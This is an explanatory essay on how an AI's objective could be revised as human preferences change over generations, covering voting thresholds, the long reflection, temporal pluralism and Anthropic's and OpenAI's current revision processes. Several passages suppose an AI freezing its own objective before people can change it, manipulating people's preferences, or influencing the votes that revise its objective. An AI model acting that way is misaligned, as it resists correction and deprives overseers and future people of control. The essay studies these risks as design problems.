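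A dynamic AI would switch to Keep when Ann changed her mind, and nobody would need to organize a vote. But if it can rewrite itself, it may freeze its objective before the switch, as Wei Dai argued. It may also gain by making people easier to please, while a static AI may gain by keeping people as they were. A dynamic AI would need to monitor people continually to learn what they want, which threatens their privacy. It would also need a rule for ignoring passing moods, or it might go back and forth between Use and Keep and finish neither.

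With scheduled renewal, passing moods between votes do not affect the AI, but it responds more slowly to lasting changes. In the earlier example of cohort replacement, a majority favours Keep after 17 years. Under Jefferson's rule, the first renewal comes when half of the original adults have died, which takes 25 years if two of the original 100 die each year. By then 55 percent favour Keep, so the AI changes course, which a snapshot AI would never do. But if Use spends the stock evenly over 30 years, five-sixths of it is already gone. More frequent votes would save more of the stock but would bring the instability that worried Madison.

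Designers could avoid much of this by giving the first powerful AI a narrow objective and leaving the large questions for later. Yudkowsky would build an AI for limited tasks before attempting CEV. Ann and Ben's AI could measure the resource and search for substitutes without choosing between Use and Keep. Cara's fate would then depend on ordinary politics, which can at least change. But whoever assigns the tasks would gain a great deal of power. They could ask for better drills this year and more pipelines the next, and so bring about Use without anyone deciding on it.

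### The long reflection

The philosopher Toby Ord proposes in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity should first make itself safe from catastrophes that would destroy its future, then take its time to work out what kind of future would be best, and only afterwards try to bring it about. He calls the second stage the Long Reflection. The philosopher William MacAskill defends a similar idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Under this proposal people do the thinking themselves, whereas CEV relies on an AI's forecast of what they would conclude.

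If the reflection lasted for centuries, most of the people taking part would be born after it began. Cara and Dev could speak for themselves, so nobody would have to guess their scores. But they would grow up under arrangements made by the first participants, which would affect what they came to value.

However, the ban on irreversible steps favors some policies over others. Ann and Ben can't restore the stock once they have spent it, so for them a long reflection means Keep. Ann doesn't get her way for as long as the reflection lasts, even if everyone eventually decides that she was right. Robin Hanson has also objected that holding everybody back for so long would take a powerful world government.

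Delay does more harm if a powerful AI could help people in the meantime. About 60 million people die each year, and a cure that comes after the reflection would be too late for those who die during it. Ord takes a much longer view. The expansion of the universe puts some galaxies beyond our reach each year, but they are less than a billionth of those we could otherwise reach, so by that measure a few centuries hardly matter. But if Ann is ill, she could still die before a cure arrives. Designers could allow the AI to cure diseases during the reflection and forbid only steps that close off options, though people may disagree about which steps those are. Curing ageing, for instance, would change who is alive to take part in the reflection.

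### Serving different people at different times

An AI that can't satisfy everyone with one decision might satisfy them in turn. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, call this temporal pluralism. In their scheme, a status function measures how well things have gone so far for each of *n* people, a filter picks when to check, and an aggregation function combines the results into one score.

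They illustrate it with an AI that books restaurants for five friends. After every ten dinners, it counts how often each friend has had their preferred type of restaurant, and its score is the product of all those counts. With only two friends, suppose Ann likes Italian food, Ben likes Thai, and the AI books twenty dinners:

| | Counts after 10 dinners (Ann, Ben) | Counts after 20 dinners (Ann, Ben) | Product |
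|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Italian, then ten Thai | 10, 0 | 10, 10 | 0 |
| Alternating | 5, 5 | 10, 10 | 2,500 |

Both schedules would score 100 if they were checked only at the end, because Ben's long wait wouldn't count. If they were checked after every dinner, every schedule would score 0, because somebody always misses out on the first night. Klassen and colleagues accept that a standard checked this often may be impossible to meet. They leave open which version suits people best, and suggest studying how people already use turns and queues.

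The scheme allows for disagreement, but its rules and its list of *n* people are fixed. Adding Cara before she is born would give her a count of 0 at the early checks, which would make the whole product 0 whatever the AI did. Designers would have to leave her out until she was born, so the list would depend on who is born. Klassen and colleagues also point out that people with less varied preferences may be easier to satisfy, which could give an AI an incentive to manipulate them.

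Taking turns also works badly when one person's turn uses up what the next person's turn depends on. The AI can follow Keep for ten years and then Use, but if it follows Use until the stock is gone, nothing is left to keep, so Ben's turn would have to come first.

### Who controls the amendment rule?

Madison's point about majority rule applies to all these designs. Somebody has to choose the rule for changing an AI's objective before the people bound by that rule are born.

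The voting threshold could decide the outcome. In the example of cohort replacement, support for Keep rises steadily and levels off at 70 percent when the last of the original adults has died. If the AI starts with Use, a simple majority can switch it to Keep after 17 years. A two-thirds majority takes 45 years to form, by which time the stock is gone. A three-quarters majority never forms. For designers who want Use, a demanding amendment rule therefore has the same effect as fixing Use as the objective.

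One reply is that people can also amend the amendment rule, as men did when they voted to let women vote. CEV's power to replace itself serves the same purpose. If a simple majority may lower the three-quarters threshold, it will do so and then choose Keep. But then the threshold doesn't protect anybody. A high threshold protects people only if changing it requires the same high majority, and then it binds later generations much as a fixed objective would.

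A group that wins one renewal might cancel the next. To prevent this, designers would have to make the requirement to hold renewals permanent. MacAskill calls a general form of this problem the lock-in paradox: we may need to lock in some institutions to avoid a more thorough lock-in of values. This seems worthwhile, because a permanent guarantee that Cara can vote constrains her far less than a permanent decision in favour of Use. The guarantee still has to be enforced, though, and if the AI enforces it, nobody can revise the AI's understanding of what counts as a fair vote.

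### Changes that a revision rule should resist

An objective left open to revision follows bad changes in people's preferences as readily as good ones. If a population becomes crueller, or propaganda misleads it, an objective fixed earlier would serve people better. Nobody can guarantee that later preferences will be wiser, and the designers' view of which changes are improvements comes from their own time.

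Designers could at least require changes to last. In the earlier example, an AI persuades Ann and Ben to favour Keep just before a count, but at a second count ten months later they favour Use again. Requiring both counts to agree before changing the objective would leave Use in place. The rule would protect less against an AI that talks to Ann every day, because its influence wouldn't wear off between counts. Bob's case showed that retraining on new answers can fail for the same reason.

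An AI that cares which objective it will have next has a reason to influence the people who revise its objective. The task-based system that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues sketch wouldn't care, so it would have no such reason. Until somebody can build such a system at scale, designers could keep the AI away from the revision process, though this is difficult if voters get most of their information from the AI.

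A right to revise is also worth little after an irreversible act. Designers can estimate when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose Ann has a probability *q* of changing her mind before the first renewal. If the AI starts Use now, she and Ben end up with 16 points if she doesn't change and 9 if she does. If it follows Keep until the renewal and then does what they prefer, they get 17 points if she changes. If she doesn't, they get 16 minus *c*, where *c* is the cost of starting Use late. Waiting is better when

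$$17q + (16 - c)(1 - q) > 9q + 16(1 - q)$$

which simplifies to 8*q* > *c*(1 − *q*). If the delay costs 2 points, waiting is better once *q* exceeds 1/5. If it costs 4 points, which is as bad for early Ann and Ben as never using the stock at all, the threshold is 1/3.

The sum treats a point for later Ann as equal to a point for early Ann. An AI with a snapshot objective wouldn't weigh them equally, because waiting only loses points under early Ann's preferences. So designers who want the AI to keep options open have to give it some concern for later preferences from the start, or forbid irreversible steps directly.

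### What AI developers do now

Today's developers revise the documents that describe how their models should behave, and keep the final decision for themselves. Anthropic published its first constitution for its model Claude in May 2023 and replaced it on 21 January 2026. One reason, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026), was that Claude struggled to apply the old guidelines to new situations. The new constitution is an 84-page document that explains the reasons behind the values Anthropic wants Claude to follow (Mor, Abend and colleagues, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses it directly in training and that it includes absolute bans, such as one on helping to make bioweapons.

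*Anthropic unveils new constitution for Claude emphasizing understanding over rule following* describes the constitution as both the "final authority" on Claude's behaviour and a "living document", so it binds Claude, but Anthropic can rewrite it. The company asked outside experts for feedback. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* reports that when priorities conflict, Claude should generally give top priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight "during the current phase of development". That wording suggests the priority may change later but sets no date, whereas Jefferson wanted laws to expire on a schedule.

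OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, first published in 2024. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) commits itself to keeping humanity in control of how AI behaviour is shaped. The document ranks instructions by authority. Users and developers can change many default behaviours, but only OpenAI can revise the top-ranked "root" rules, which they can't override. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee may propose a change and that a group drawn from many departments approves the final text. OpenAI wants to be able to revise the document without making it "an unstable moving target", a concern Madison also had about constitutions.

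OpenAI adds that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It wants them to follow instructions within limits, which is closer to the narrow first objective than to a sum of everyone's preferences over whole futures. Revisions can also be small. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an update of 18 August 2026 that clarified how models should interact with teenagers and respond to false premises, and removed guidance that newer models no longer need.

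Both companies have asked members of the public for their views. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment*, published on 27 August 2025, compared people's preferences with the company's Model Spec. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who had to read English and about a third of whom lived in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. Their rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time with those of an AI model that applied the Spec. That figure may overstate how well the Spec matches people's preferences, because developers had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, and OpenAI chose the prompts.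 The company adopted some of the changes that the disagreements suggested and rejected or postponed others. It was less likely to accept changes to rules with higher authority, so the public had least influence on the rules that users can't override.

OpenAI had tried this before. In an earlier post, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company said it wanted much broader public input in future and mentioned pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. But asking a new group different questions isn't the same as asking again on a schedule, and OpenAI acknowledges that its methods don't yet capture how principles shift over time.

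AI systems already take part in the revisions. In one version of the 2025 exercise, a model studied where people disagreed with the Spec, proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the AI ranker closer to their answers. In another, a researcher wrote the proposals after reading people's reasons, and noticed a concern about indirect signs of suicidal intent that the automated method had missed. OpenAI expects the researcher's method to become impractical as more people participate. It also warns that a process with many automated parts may not have enough legitimacy, because people find those parts harder to interpret.
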